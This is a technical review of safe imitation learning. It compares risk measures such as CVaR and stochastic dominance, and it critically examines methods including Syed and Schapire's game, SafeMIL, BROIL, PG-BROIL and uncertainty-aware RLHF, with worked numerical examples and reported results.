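Suppose a person steers a delivery robot by remote control straight across the open floor of a warehouse. Most of her runs get a penalty of 10, but one in ten ends in a collision with a forklift and gets a penalty of 50. An agent trained on her recordings takes a narrow aisle between the shelves instead. Most of its runs get a penalty of 12, but in one out of five the robot scrapes a shelf and gets a penalty of 30. Whether the agent is safer than she is depends on the measure, because its accidents are less severe but more frequent.

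| | Demonstrator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 14 | 15.6 |
| CVaR at 10% | 50 | 30 |
| CVaR at 50% | 18 | 19.2 |
| Runs in which the robot hits something | 10% | 20% |
| Average cost if forklift collisions double | 18 | 15.6 |
| Average cost if goods stick out and scrapes triple | 14 | 22.8 |

"Safer" can mean a lower CVaR under the same cost function. If the worst tenth of the agent's runs have an average cost of 30 and the worst tenth of the demonstrator's have an average cost of 50, the agent is safer at the 10% level. But the two could tie at 20%, and the demonstrator could have the lower CVaR at every higher level. A claim that the agent is safer therefore has to state the level. It also has to state whether the CVaR is over runs or over the agent's beliefs about what the demonstrator wants.

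A stricter claim is first-order stochastic dominance, which means the agent's cost is no higher than the demonstrator's at any quantile. Neither policy in the table dominates the other, because her lowest-cost 90% of runs have lower costs than the agent's and her highest-cost 10% have higher costs. If the agent instead crosses the open floor as she does but brakes in time for half of the forklifts she would have hit, its cost is 10 in 95% of runs and 50 in 5%, and it dominates her. An agent can dominate without lowering CVaR, which at 5% is 50 for both here. Dominance also compares distributions, not individual runs, so the agent may sometimes collide where she would have got through.

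The third possible claim is that the agent breaks a rule less often than the demonstrator. If the rule is to touch nothing, the demonstrator in the aisle breaks it less often than the agent, although her violations are more serious. Researchers often state such rules as limits in a constrained Markov decision process, where a policy counts as safe if the average total of each safety cost stays within its limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a limit of one contact per run allows a policy that makes a hundred contacts in one run out of a hundred and none in the others.

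Some work calls an agent "safe" if it follows rules only as well as the demonstrator does. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, give the agent a reward for the task but don't tell it the rules that the demonstrator followed. The reward may conflict with those rules, so they also limit how far the agent's occupancy measure may move from the demonstrator's. They expect the agent to enter forbidden situations about as often as the demonstrator does. This is a form of matching, though it does protect the demonstrator's standard of safety when the agent pursues reward.

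Finally, the agent may lose less than the demonstrator when conditions differ from those in the recordings. In the warehouse, the agent loses less if there are more forklifts, but the demonstrator loses less if the shelves are untidy.

Each of these claims differs from the claim that the agent does better on average. The agent in the aisle does 1.6 worse per run on average but has a lower CVaR at 10%. Dominance implies an average at least as good, but a better average implies nothing about the tail, as the choice between Safe and Risky showed.

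An agent can't learn from the demonstrations alone which departures from them are improvements. If the agent has the same abilities as the demonstrator and assumes that she did the best she could by her own standards, no departure can improve on her by those standards. If it assumes that she could have done better, it still has to learn which departures would be better. Each of the methods below gets that information from outside the demonstrations.

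### A game against the worst possible priorities

The oldest of these methods needs only a list of things that are good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) responds to an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng that matches the demonstrator's average features, such as her speed and her distance from other cars. Since the unknown reward is a weighted sum of those features, the agent does almost as well as she does. Syed and Schapire point out that if her behaviour is far from the best available, the agent's will be too.

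They turn the problem into a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the agent look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. With features that are all bad, such as minutes late and near misses, the agent looks for

v = the maximum over policies of the minimum over features i of [c_i(demonstrator) − c_i(agent)],

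where c_i is the average amount of feature i per run. The minimum is over single features because the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the agent has improved least. The value v can't be negative, since the agent could simply copy the demonstrator and get zero.

Suppose the demonstrator is always 8 minutes late and has 5 near misses on every trip. The agent can drive fast, arriving 4 minutes late with 7 near misses, or carefully, arriving 10 minutes late with 1 near miss. Either way it does worse than she does on one feature. If it tosses a coin before each trip, it averages 7 minutes late and 4 near misses, which is one minute and one near miss better than she does. The agent now beats her on average however lateness and near misses are weighted, even though it has no estimate of how many minutes a near miss is worth.

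As in one-sided matching, this is possible only because the ban on negative weights builds in the assumption that near misses are bad. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) notes that anyone who doesn't want to assume the signs of the weights can add the negative of each feature to the list. Doing so removes the assumption about near misses.

The number of features also matters. With a single feature, the agent knows the reward up to scale and can ignore the demonstrator. If each combination of situation and action has its own feature, the agent can't improve on all of them, because visiting one combination less often means visiting another more often. In that case v is zero, and the agent has to copy her occupancy measure. Syed and colleagues therefore treat the number of features as a measure of how much the agent knows.

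The algorithm of 2007 finds the agent's policy in rounds:

- Start with equal weights on all features.
- Find the best policy for the current weights.
- Raise the weights of the features on which that policy compares badly with the demonstrator, and lower the others.
- After many rounds, give the agent all the policies found so far. It picks one at random before each run and keeps to it until the end.

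With enough rounds and demonstrations, the agent's average reward is at least the demonstrator's plus v, minus a small error. Syed and colleagues call the extra v "a kind of insurance against bad experts", because it can be large when the demonstrator performs poorly. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The algorithm also works without a demonstrator, finding the policy with the best result under the least favourable weights.

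All of this concerns averages. In the driving example, half of the agent's trips have 7 near misses, while the demonstrator never has more than 5. The agent averages fewer near misses than the demonstrator, but its CVaR at 50% is higher. Syed and Schapire say the agent's policy "dominates" when its average is better on every feature, a much weaker condition than stochastic dominance.

The 2008 version finds the policy with a linear program, which was up to a hundred times faster in experiments. Instead of choosing one of several policies for each run, it uses a single policy that randomises at each step and has the same average features. Syed and colleagues wanted a single policy because it is simpler and more natural. This change can also alter the risk, as tossing a coin at each step instead of once per run did in the two-step task. Their guarantee doesn't cover the change in risk.

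The list of features must also be complete. If the demonstrator avoids a wet patch of floor that no feature describes, an agent that copies her avoids it too, but an agent trying to improve on her may drive through it. Syed and Schapire account for this in their theorem with an error term that grows with the part of the reward the features can't express.

### Rankings and examples of risky behaviour

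Someone who can't list the relevant features may still be able to judge which of two recordings is better. T-REX (Brown, Niekum and two colleagues, 2019) learns a reward function that gives higher-ranked recordings a higher total, and the agent then maximises that reward. D-REX, from the same year, produces its own ranking by adding noise to a cloned policy, assuming that more noise makes a run worse. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) note in *SafeMIL* that producing this ranking requires the agent to act in the environment during training, which may be dangerous.

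Both methods can extrapolate beyond the demonstrator's best score, but a higher score isn't necessarily safer. If someone ranks three crash-free recordings of a drive at 40, 50 and 60 km/h by arrival time, the agent may learn that faster is better and drive at 80. It would then beat the demonstrator's best time but probably be more likely to crash. For extrapolation to make the agent safer, the ranking would have to reflect danger.

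SafeMIL asks for recordings that somebody has marked as risky. Burnwal and colleagues argue that these are often easy to find, since accidents leave records, whereas few people could assign a safety cost to every moment of a drive. The agent also gets a larger set of unlabelled recordings, some risky and some not. It sees neither rewards nor costs, and it can't try anything out during training. The method repeats these steps:

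- Draw a batch of 128 short fragments from the risky recordings and another from the unlabelled ones.
- Estimate a cost between 0 and 1 for every step, add up the costs in each fragment, and average over the batch.
- Adjust the estimates so that the risky batch becomes more expensive than the unlabelled one.
- Clone the unlabelled recordings with a weight of exp(−estimated cost/β) on each, so that those that look risky count for little.

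At the β of 0.5 that Burnwal and colleagues use, one extra unit of estimated cost reduces a recording's weight by 86%.

The method uses batches because an unlabelled recording may itself be risky. If one in ten is safe, a single draw finds a safe one 10% of the time, but a batch of 64 whole recordings contains at least one 99.9% of the time. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the risky batch then has the higher true cost, assuming that all risky recordings cost about the same. The proof relies heavily on this assumption, because one safe recording among 64 lowers the average cost by less than 2%, and ordinary variation among the risky ones could easily outweigh that. In their tests on a simulated swimming robot, larger batches made the agent safer up to a point, but on a navigation task the effect of batch size was small and inconsistent.

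They ran the full comparison on six simulated tasks, each with 50 risky and 200 unlabelled recordings. In three of the tasks, robots called Walker, Swimmer and Ant had to move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot had to circle close to a boundary (Circle), reach a series of goals (Goal) or press a series of buttons (Button) without entering hazardous areas. The table gives the safety cost of the average run and of the worst 20% of runs, minus that of a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs. Lower is better. The ranking method is a version of T-REX that ranks every unlabelled recording above every risky one.

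| Average / worst 20% | Plain cloning | Ranking method | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 / 61.1 | 9.3 / 34.2 | 1.2 / 7.0 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 / 222.0 | 60.4 / 180.7 | 10.2 / 56.5 |
| Ant | 38.5 / 128.1 | 25.7 / 99.0 | 0.9 / 5.3 |
| Circle | 83.4 / 227.0 | 4.8 / 28.1 | 39.2 / 106.5 |
| Goal | 10.3 / 49.0 | 11.0 / 54.0 | 5.6 / 40.7 |
| Button | −10.7 / 85.5 | −15.1 / 65.1 | −10.3 / 97.2 |

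On the three speed-limit tasks, SafeMIL was far safer than the alternatives, both on average and in the worst runs, and it kept most of the reward. On Circle, the ranking method was much better. On Button, SafeMIL was no better than cloning all the unlabelled recordings, including the risky ones. All three methods had a lower average cost on Button than the reference policy, but the worst fifth of their runs had costs 65 to 97 higher than that policy's. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best competing method, but the six ratios behind that median range from 0.12 to about 30.

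These agents are safer than the demonstrations in the modest sense that they are safer than the mixture of recordings they learned from. On Walker, the safe recordings in the data had an average cost of 12 and the risky ones 325. SafeMIL succeeds if it identifies and copies the safe recordings. It can find behaviour safer than the best of them only by accident.

### Imitating a run that succeeded by luck

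A recording can also look safer than the behaviour that produced it. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* tests an agent that imitates a lucky run but allows for the chance that its own luck will be worse. The agent compares its own occupancy measure with that of the recording. The mismatch is the sum of the squared differences, and the agent minimises

(1/β) × ln E[exp(β × mismatch)].

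The entropic risk measure approaches the average mismatch as β nears zero and the worst case as β grows. It isn't a coherent measure, since doubling every mismatch can more than double the risk. To choose each action, the agent simulates many continuations of its run and favours the actions that led to a low score.

In the small version, where the demonstrator takes a risky action twice and avoids an inescapable state, a higher β made the agent's worst mismatches smaller and its typical ones larger. The larger version uses a grid of 100 squares, 20 of them difficult terrain. On a difficult square, the agent has a 10% chance of getting stuck, then a 1% chance per step of getting free. The demonstrator follows a fixed 99-step route through all the squares and never gets stuck, because the experimenters exempted it from that risk. An agent that tried to repeat the route would have about a 12%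 chance (0.9²⁰) of never getting stuck.

| β | Average mismatch | Median mismatch | Worst of 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.192 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

For the first 40 steps, the most cautious agent departs from the demonstrator by almost never entering difficult terrain and concentrating on the ordinary squares in the recording. It then visits the difficult squares more often, making up for the ones it skipped. With the two lower values of β, the agent enters difficult terrain from the beginning. The experimenters attribute the cautious agent's delay to discounting, which gives later steps less weight, so getting stuck late in the run worsens the match less than getting stuck early.

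The cautious agent postpones much of the danger instead of avoiding it. Its objective doesn't penalize getting stuck itself, only the resulting difference from the recording. For a real robot, a breakdown at step 90 might be as bad as one at step 10. An agent meant to avoid breakdowns would need a penalty for them, as well as the two things this agent already has, a value for β and a simulator with the true chances of getting stuck. The lucky recording supplies none of the three.

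### When conditions differ from the recordings

Demonstrators often work in better conditions than the agent will meet. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) consider a simulated drone that learns from a planning program. The planner flies the drone around a circle with a radius of 0.8 in still air, and the agent has to do the same while random forces push it. The drone must not go beyond 0.8 in either of two directions. Since the circle just touches both boundaries, even a perfect copy of the planner has no margin for error at those points.

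Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's training objective has one part for robustness and another for safety. The robustness part trains the agent to choose what the planner would choose, both at the recorded positions and under the worst distribution of positions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of them. The recordings contain no commands for positions off the path, so Aboudonia and Hovakimyan estimate those commands from how the planner's commands change around each recorded position. They can do this because their demonstrator is a program whose formulas they know, and it would be harder with a human pilot.

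For safety, the agent predicts where its next command will take the drone and pays a penalty if the CVaR of its distance beyond a boundary is above zero, again under the worst distribution within ρ. For straight boundaries this amounts to a simple margin. With n boundaries and a tail fraction δ, the predicted position must be at least

ρ / √(δ/n)

inside each one. For two boundaries and a tail of 5%, the margin is 6.3 times ρ, and for a tail of 1% it is 14 times ρ. It is so much larger than ρ because a distribution can stay within the permitted distance while its worst 1% lies far out, provided that the rest hardly moves. (The square root appears because Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances.) The CVaR here describes the drone's position one step ahead, not the total cost of a run.

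The researchers trained the agent on ten recordings and simulated it repeatedly from different starting points. A standard imitation agent followed the circle well in still air but drifted away from it when disturbed. Adding a separate controller that counteracts disturbances during flight brought it closer to the circle. The drone still entered the forbidden area in all three tests. With both the new objective and the controller, it followed the circle where the boundaries were far away and, by design, left the demonstrated path to cut inside the circle where they were near.

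This demonstrates the idea clearly but is weak evidence of how well it works. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan plot flight paths but don't report a violation rate. They also introduced the robust comparison and the safety margin together, so the margin alone might have been enough to keep the drone out of the forbidden area. The agent was given the location of that area and a model of the drone's motion, neither of which it could have learned from ten circles in still air. They chose ρ by experiment instead of deriving it from the strength of the disturbances, and a gust stronger than ρ allows for can still push the drone into the forbidden area.

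## Caution when the demonstrator's aims are uncertain

Suppose a car meets an object on the road that was not in its demonstrations. If it assumes the worst about everything unfamiliar, it may behave like Brown and colleagues' example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. If it acts on its best guess about what the demonstrator wanted, it may drive over the object because that guess happens to assign a low penalty to doing so. Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), lies between these extremes. Whoever deploys the agent decides how cautious it should be, and would presumably want more caution from a car than from a robot vacuuming an unfamiliar carpet.

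### Scoring one policy under many possible costs

BROIL chooses a policy as follows:

- Draw many cost functions that could explain the demonstrations.
- Work out the policy's average cost per run under each of them.
- Find the policy with the lowest value of λ × (the mean of these scores) + (1 − λ) × (their CVaR).

The CVaR here is over the agent's beliefs about the cost function. At the 5% level, it is the average score under the least favourable 5% of cost functions, where each score is an average over runs.

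For example, a robot has to cross a room. A detour over familiar floor costs 4. A shortcut costs 2 plus the cost of one unfamiliar tile, which is 1 with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1, as far as the agent can tell. The tile costs 2.7 on average, so the shortcut costs 4.7, and even a risk-neutral agent takes the detour. If the bad cost is 8 instead of 18, the shortcut's mean falls to 3.7, but its CVaR at 10% is 10. The agent then takes the shortcut only if

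λ × 3.7 + (1 − λ) × 10 < 4,

which requires a λ above about 0.95, or a tail weight below 0.05. Here a little caution is enough to change the decision.

The probabilities come from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a prior belief about the costs and updates it on the recordings. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × the lowest average cost that can follow it). The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best action. Suppose one recording shows her facing the same choice and taking the detour. With β = 1, she would do so 27% of the time if the tile cost 1 and almost always if it cost 8, so the probability that the tile is bad rises from 10% to 29%. With β = 10, she would hardly ever take the detour if the tile cost 1, so the probability rises above 99.9%. But if she always started from a place where the tile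 was out of her way, her recordings contain no information about it and the probability stays at 10%.

Brown and colleagues describe each cost function by weights on a few features and sample the weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes them a little at a time and tends to keep changes that make the recordings more probable. Every change requires solving the whole task again, so they expected BROIL to be difficult to apply to complex control tasks.

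### The linear program

Once the agent has its sample of cost functions, it can find the best policy with a linear program. Its main variables are the entries of the occupancy measure u, where u(s, a) is how often the agent takes action a in situation s, with later steps discounted by a factor γ.

First, the policy's average cost under cost function i, written Cᵢ, is the sum of u(s, a) × cᵢ(s, a) over all situations and actions, so it is linear in u.

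Second, u has to be something a policy can produce. The agent can only leave a situation as often as it starts there or arrives there, so for every situation s,

Σₐ u(s, a) = (the probability of starting in s) + γ × Σ u(s′, a′) × (the probability that a′ in s′ leads to s).

Third, the CVaR of the scores is the minimum over ν of ν + (1/α) × Σ pᵢ × max(Cᵢ − ν, 0), where pᵢ is the probability of cost function i and α is the tail fraction. The agent is already minimising over u, so it can choose ν and u together.

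Fourth, the max is not linear, so a new variable zᵢ takes its place, with the conditions zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ Cᵢ − ν. A larger zᵢ makes the objective worse, so the program pushes each one down until it equals the max. The result is

minimise λ × Σ pᵢCᵢ + (1 − λ) × (ν + (1/α) × Σ pᵢzᵢ).

The agent then reads off its policy by dividing each u(s, a) by the total for that situation. (The appendix of the BROIL paper states the program for rewards and prints a plus sign before the z term where a minus belongs. As printed, the program could improve its objective without limit by making z larger.)

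BROIL took about two minutes on a laptop to solve a grid with 3,600 squares, given the sample of reward functions. Brown and colleagues compare this with an earlier method that optimises CVaR over chance with a known reward, which took two hours on a grid of similar size. BROIL is faster partly because its kind of risk requires only an average under each cost function, whereas an agent that optimises CVaR over runs has to track a running total.

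### Low cost or low regret

Brown and colleagues offer two versions of the objective. The robust version scores a policy by its average cost, and the baseline-regret version subtracts the demonstrator's average cost under the same cost function. The two can lead to opposite choices when the agent is also unsure how costly familiar floor is.

Suppose the demonstrator took the detour, which crosses four white tiles, instead of the shortcut, which crosses two white tiles and a red one. The agent assigns 80% probability to every tile having a penalty of 1, and 10% to white tiles having a penalty of 1 and red tiles 8. It assigns the remaining 10% to white tiles having a penalty of 3 and red tiles 4, in which case crossing fewer tiles matters most.

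| | Tiles all cheap (80%) | Red very bad (10%) | Every step expensive (10%) | Mean | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour: cost | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Shortcut: cost | 3 | 10 | 10 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Detour: regret | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut: regret | −1 | 6 | −2 | −0.4 | 6 |

The robust agent takes the shortcut for every value of λ, because in its worst case every step is heavily penalized and the shortcut has fewer steps. The regret agent takes the shortcut only if λ is above about 0.94, because the demonstrator never stepped on red and would have done much better than the agent if red is very bad.

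The regret version is closer to the ordinary meaning of "safer than the demonstrations". An agent that can reproduce the demonstrator's occupancy measure can always achieve zero regret, so at λ = 0 the best policy's average regret over the agent's least favourable beliefs is never above zero. This guarantee holds only under the agent's own beliefs and only for averages over runs. The robust version gives no guarantee relative to the demonstrator. In the example, its agent would have a cost of 10 where the demonstrator's was 4.

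### Machine replacement and an ambiguous demonstration

The first experiment has no demonstrator. A factory must decide when to replace expensive parts in machines that pass through four stages of ageing. Replacing parts has an uncertain cost with a symmetric distribution. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, and this tail of the distribution gets longer as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 cost functions from these priors and set CVaR to the worst 1%, or 20 functions.

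The policy never replaces any parts at λ = 1. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values produce policies with slightly lower average performance but a much shorter tail.

Randomising makes sense here because each score is an average over runs. Suppose a robot must cross either a red tile or a blue one. One colour carries a penalty of 3 and the other a penalty of 10, and the robot considers either colour equally likely to be the worse one. If it always takes red, its average penalty is 10 if red is the worse tile. If it tosses a coin before each run, its average is 6.5 whichever tile is worse, so its CVaR at 50% drops from 10 to 6.5. This protects someone who bears the penalties of many runs, but the chance of a penalty of 10 in any single run is one half with or without the coin.

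The second experiment does involve imitation. The agent sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares with an exit in the bottom right corner. The demonstrator reaches the exit using only white squares. This suggests that white is better than red and that leaving is good, but it shows little about how bad red is or what to do in the top right of the grid, where the demonstrator never went and the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions that fit the demonstration and used CVaR at 5%.

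The policy for the mean reward takes a shortcut through red squares. With λ at 0, the regret policy avoids red entirely, and it becomes more willing to cross red as λ rises. The robust policy at λ = 0 still goes through a red square on the far right. Brown and colleagues explain that it has to guard against reward functions that also penalize white squares, and penalize red only slightly more, as in the example with the tiles. Even at its most cautious setting, therefore, the robust objective does not keep the agent on terrain familiar from the demonstrations.

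The way the samples are scaled may contribute to this. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change its best policy, so Brown and colleagues scale every sample so that the squares of its weights add up to 1. But the scale does affect CVaR, which compares totals between reward functions. Suppose a white square has a penalty of 0.7 and a red square 0.714 in one sample, while white has 0.01 and red 1 in another. If the detour crosses four white squares and the shortcut crosses two white and one red, their total penalties are 2.8 and 2.11 in the first sample, and 0.04 and 1.02 in the second. The shortcut's penalty in the second sample is about 25 times the detour's, but it is still lower than that of either route in the first. A robust agent would therefore mostly guard against the first kind of sample. The regret version is less affected, since the shortcut's penalty is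 0.69 lower than the detour's in the first sample and 0.98 higher in the second.

The robust policy also departs from the demonstration in one square that the demonstrator did visit. Brown and colleagues attribute this to their setting β to 10, which is low enough to allow for occasional mistakes on her part. With a large β, the robust policy matched all of her actions.

"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares BROIL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, and with the linear-programming method of Syed and colleagues, which assumes the worst possible reward weights. Both BROIL policies performed much better. The other two methods are designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of square, which made their policies move erratically and sometimes stay on the grid too long.

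This result is weaker than it looks. There was no true reward, so Brown and colleagues judged every policy by its scores on the same 2,000 samples that BROIL had used to choose its own. The linear program finds the best possible trade-off between mean and CVaR on those samples, so no competitor could have beaten it. The comparison shows how large the gap is and how differently the policies behave, but it provides no evidence that the samples describe what a demonstrator wants. Like BROIL, their version of Syed and colleagues' method also lacked information about which features are bad, which the method usually has, so it could only match the demonstrator.

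Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL "does not guarantee safety". It protects only against the possible reward functions in its sample, and these can't account for anything the features leave out.

### Larger tasks and true rewards

The linear program needs a list of all situations and the probability of each transition. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy by trial and error:

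- Run the current policy a number of times.
- Score the same runs under every sampled reward function.
- Find the threshold that separates the least favourable reward functions from the rest.
- Make actions more likely if they do well on average over the reward functions, giving extra weight to those beyond the threshold.

With λ at 0.8 and CVaR at 5%, a reward function in the worst 5% counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it (0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8, against 0.8). Scoring the same runs under many reward functions takes more computation but no additional runs, which usually require the most resources.

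In one test, a simulated robot could cross grey terrain on its way to a goal. The agent believed that the terrain carried a bonus of 5 on average, but with a 5% chance of a penalty of 500 and another 5% chance of a penalty of 40. With λ near 1, it went straight through. At 0.45 it partly avoided the terrain, and at low values it took a long detour. The policy trained at λ = 0 was worse than the one at 0.2 in both mean and CVaR, which should be impossible for CVaR if training finds the best policy. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when the objective includes only the tail. Replacing CVaR with the smoother entropic risk measure gave similar results.

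They then had agents learn from people's rankings of demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot is meant to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It learned from three pairs of runs steered by one of the researchers, with the better run in each pair marked. In Reacher, a robot arm is meant to reach a target. None of its demonstrations entered a certain region of the table, but in the test that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The results table gives averages per run with standard deviations.

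| | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
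| Mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The most informative comparison is with the agent that optimised the mean reward, which had the same beliefs as PG-BROIL but ignored risk. In TrashBot, every good run had spent a lot of time on white floor, so the mean reward was about as high for white floor as for rubbish, and this agent had little reason to collect any rubbish. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised white floor, so the PG-BROIL agent had to pick up rubbish to do reasonably well under those too. Caution about its beliefs therefore improved its average performance on the real task as well as its worst case.

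In Reacher, the rankings contained no information about the unknown region, and the sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1. Their mean happened to be slightly positive, so the risk-neutral agent often went in. PG-BROIL mostly stayed out and reached the target about as often as the risk-neutral agent. Whether staying out was right depends on what the region contained, which the demonstrations did not show.

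Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor results to its focus on chance under a single learned reward. That is one difference, but RAIL and GAIL also learned from only three good runs in TrashBot, and plain GAIL did badly too. The kind of risk and the shortage of data could both matter, and we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. They report results for the λ that worked best in TrashBot and in the Atari game Boxing, where PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored more than 1.7. Someone who doesn't know the true reward couldn't have chosen λ that way.

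Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has the clearest comparison so far of cautious and ordinary policies under a true reward. They generated 100 random grids of 64 squares and gave the agent five short demonstrations in each. They used three methods to form beliefs about the reward: ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that serves as the reference; QVIRL, their own faster approximation; and AVRIL, an older fast method. For each method, they trained one policy to maximize the mean and one to maximize CVaR at 10%. A score of 0 matches random actions under the true reward, and 100 is the best possible. The last two columns use ValueWalk's beliefs instead, under which a policy can score above 100.

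| Beliefs | Policy trained for | True reward | Mean over beliefs | Worst 10% of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL | mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL | mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |

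Caution made no difference to the average true reward with the reference beliefs. With QVIRL, it lowered that average by about four points and hardly improved results for the worst tenth of beliefs. It helped a great deal with AVRIL, whose beliefs were the worst. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL's.

Caution is meant to avoid very bad results, though, so an average over 100 grids is not the best measure of it. The margins of error give some information about such results, because they are standard errors and multiplying them by 10 gives the standard deviation between grids. Caution reduced this deviation from about 18 to 13 with ValueWalk, from 21 to 19 with QVIRL and from 48 to 11 with AVRIL. With ValueWalk, the cautious agent got the same average with less variation, so it probably had fewer bad failures.

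The policy that is best under the true reward scored −4.1 on the worst tenth of beliefs, little better than random. Bajgar and colleagues explain that it freely enters squares the demonstrator never visited, about which the agent knows almost nothing. A cautious agent has to avoid even the good squares among these because it can't tell them from the harmful ones.

### Uncertain rewards in language models

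The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses stands in for what they want while a language model is fine-tuned against it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one formula for several ways of being careful about errors in that model. With r for the uncertain reward of a response, the training should use

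−β × ln E[exp(−r/β)]

in its place. Here β is the weight on staying close to the original language model. A large β gives the mean reward and a very small one the worst case. If the beliefs about r follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

The shorter formula can underestimate the risk of rare disasters. For the shortcut that costs 3 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise, it gives an effective cost of 5.9 at β = 1, while the full formula gives 7.7. Both formulas also score each response separately, so they don't account for the benefit of hedging between responses, as BROIL does when it tosses a coin between red and blue.

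*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) comes closer to baseline regret because it defines risk as the probability of doing worse than a reference policy under the true reward. By that definition, the shortcut that had a 10% chance of being 6 worse than the demonstrator's detour would be no riskier if it were 600 worse instead. The paper names CVaR as an alternative and warns that its penalty may be too large or too small if the estimated variances are wrong. Such estimates are hard to get right. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the best one varied from case to case. CVaR depends on the tail of the beliefs, where such errors probably matter most.

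Some uses of CVaR in this literature address randomness in the agent's behavior rather than uncertainty about the demonstrator's aims. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a language model on its worst responses, as scored by a single reward model. The scores vary because the responses are random. If the reward model is wrong, the language model learns to reliably produce responses that score well by the wrong standard.

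### Covering both kinds of risk

BROIL and risk-sensitive GAIL deal with different risks, so they aren't opposites, even though BROIL aims for safety and risk-sensitive GAIL matches the demonstrator's risk. We can see the difference by comparing the shortcut over the unfamiliar tile with a third route, through a door that jams on one run in ten. The agent knows that this route costs 3 if the door opens and 10 if it jams.

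| | Unfamiliar tile | Door that jams |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Worst tenth of beliefs, averaged over runs | 10 | 3.7 |
| Worst tenth of runs, if the tile is harmless | 3 | 10 |
| Worst tenth of all combinations of belief and run | 10 | 10 |

BROIL guards against the tile but does not account for the jamming door. Risk-sensitive GAIL does respond to the door, because it compares the agent's bad runs with the demonstrator's. In a deterministic world, an agent with a fixed, deterministic policy has the same cost on every run, so its CVaR over runs equals its average cost and there is no further risk profile to match. BROIL is still useful there because the costs themselves can be uncertain, as in the experiment with red and white squares, where every move had a predictable result. When the costs are known but the world is random, BROIL minimises the average cost regardless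 of the risk.

In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent applies CVaR to its current beliefs about each action's average reward and updates those beliefs as it learns. This kind of caution fades as the beliefs become more certain, but learning doesn't change the door's one-in-ten chance of jamming.

A method that covered both could use the last row of the table. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) includes one such objective but describes it as intractable to compute. Taking CVaR over runs first and then over beliefs gives a different quantity, though it may seem easier. Suppose a route has a cost of 10 if the tile is bad and the door jams, and 3 otherwise, where each event independently has a 10% probability. The average cost over the worst tenth of all combinations is 3.7. The two-stage calculation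 gives 10 because it takes the worst tenth of runs within the worst tenth of beliefs, which is the worst 1% of combinations.

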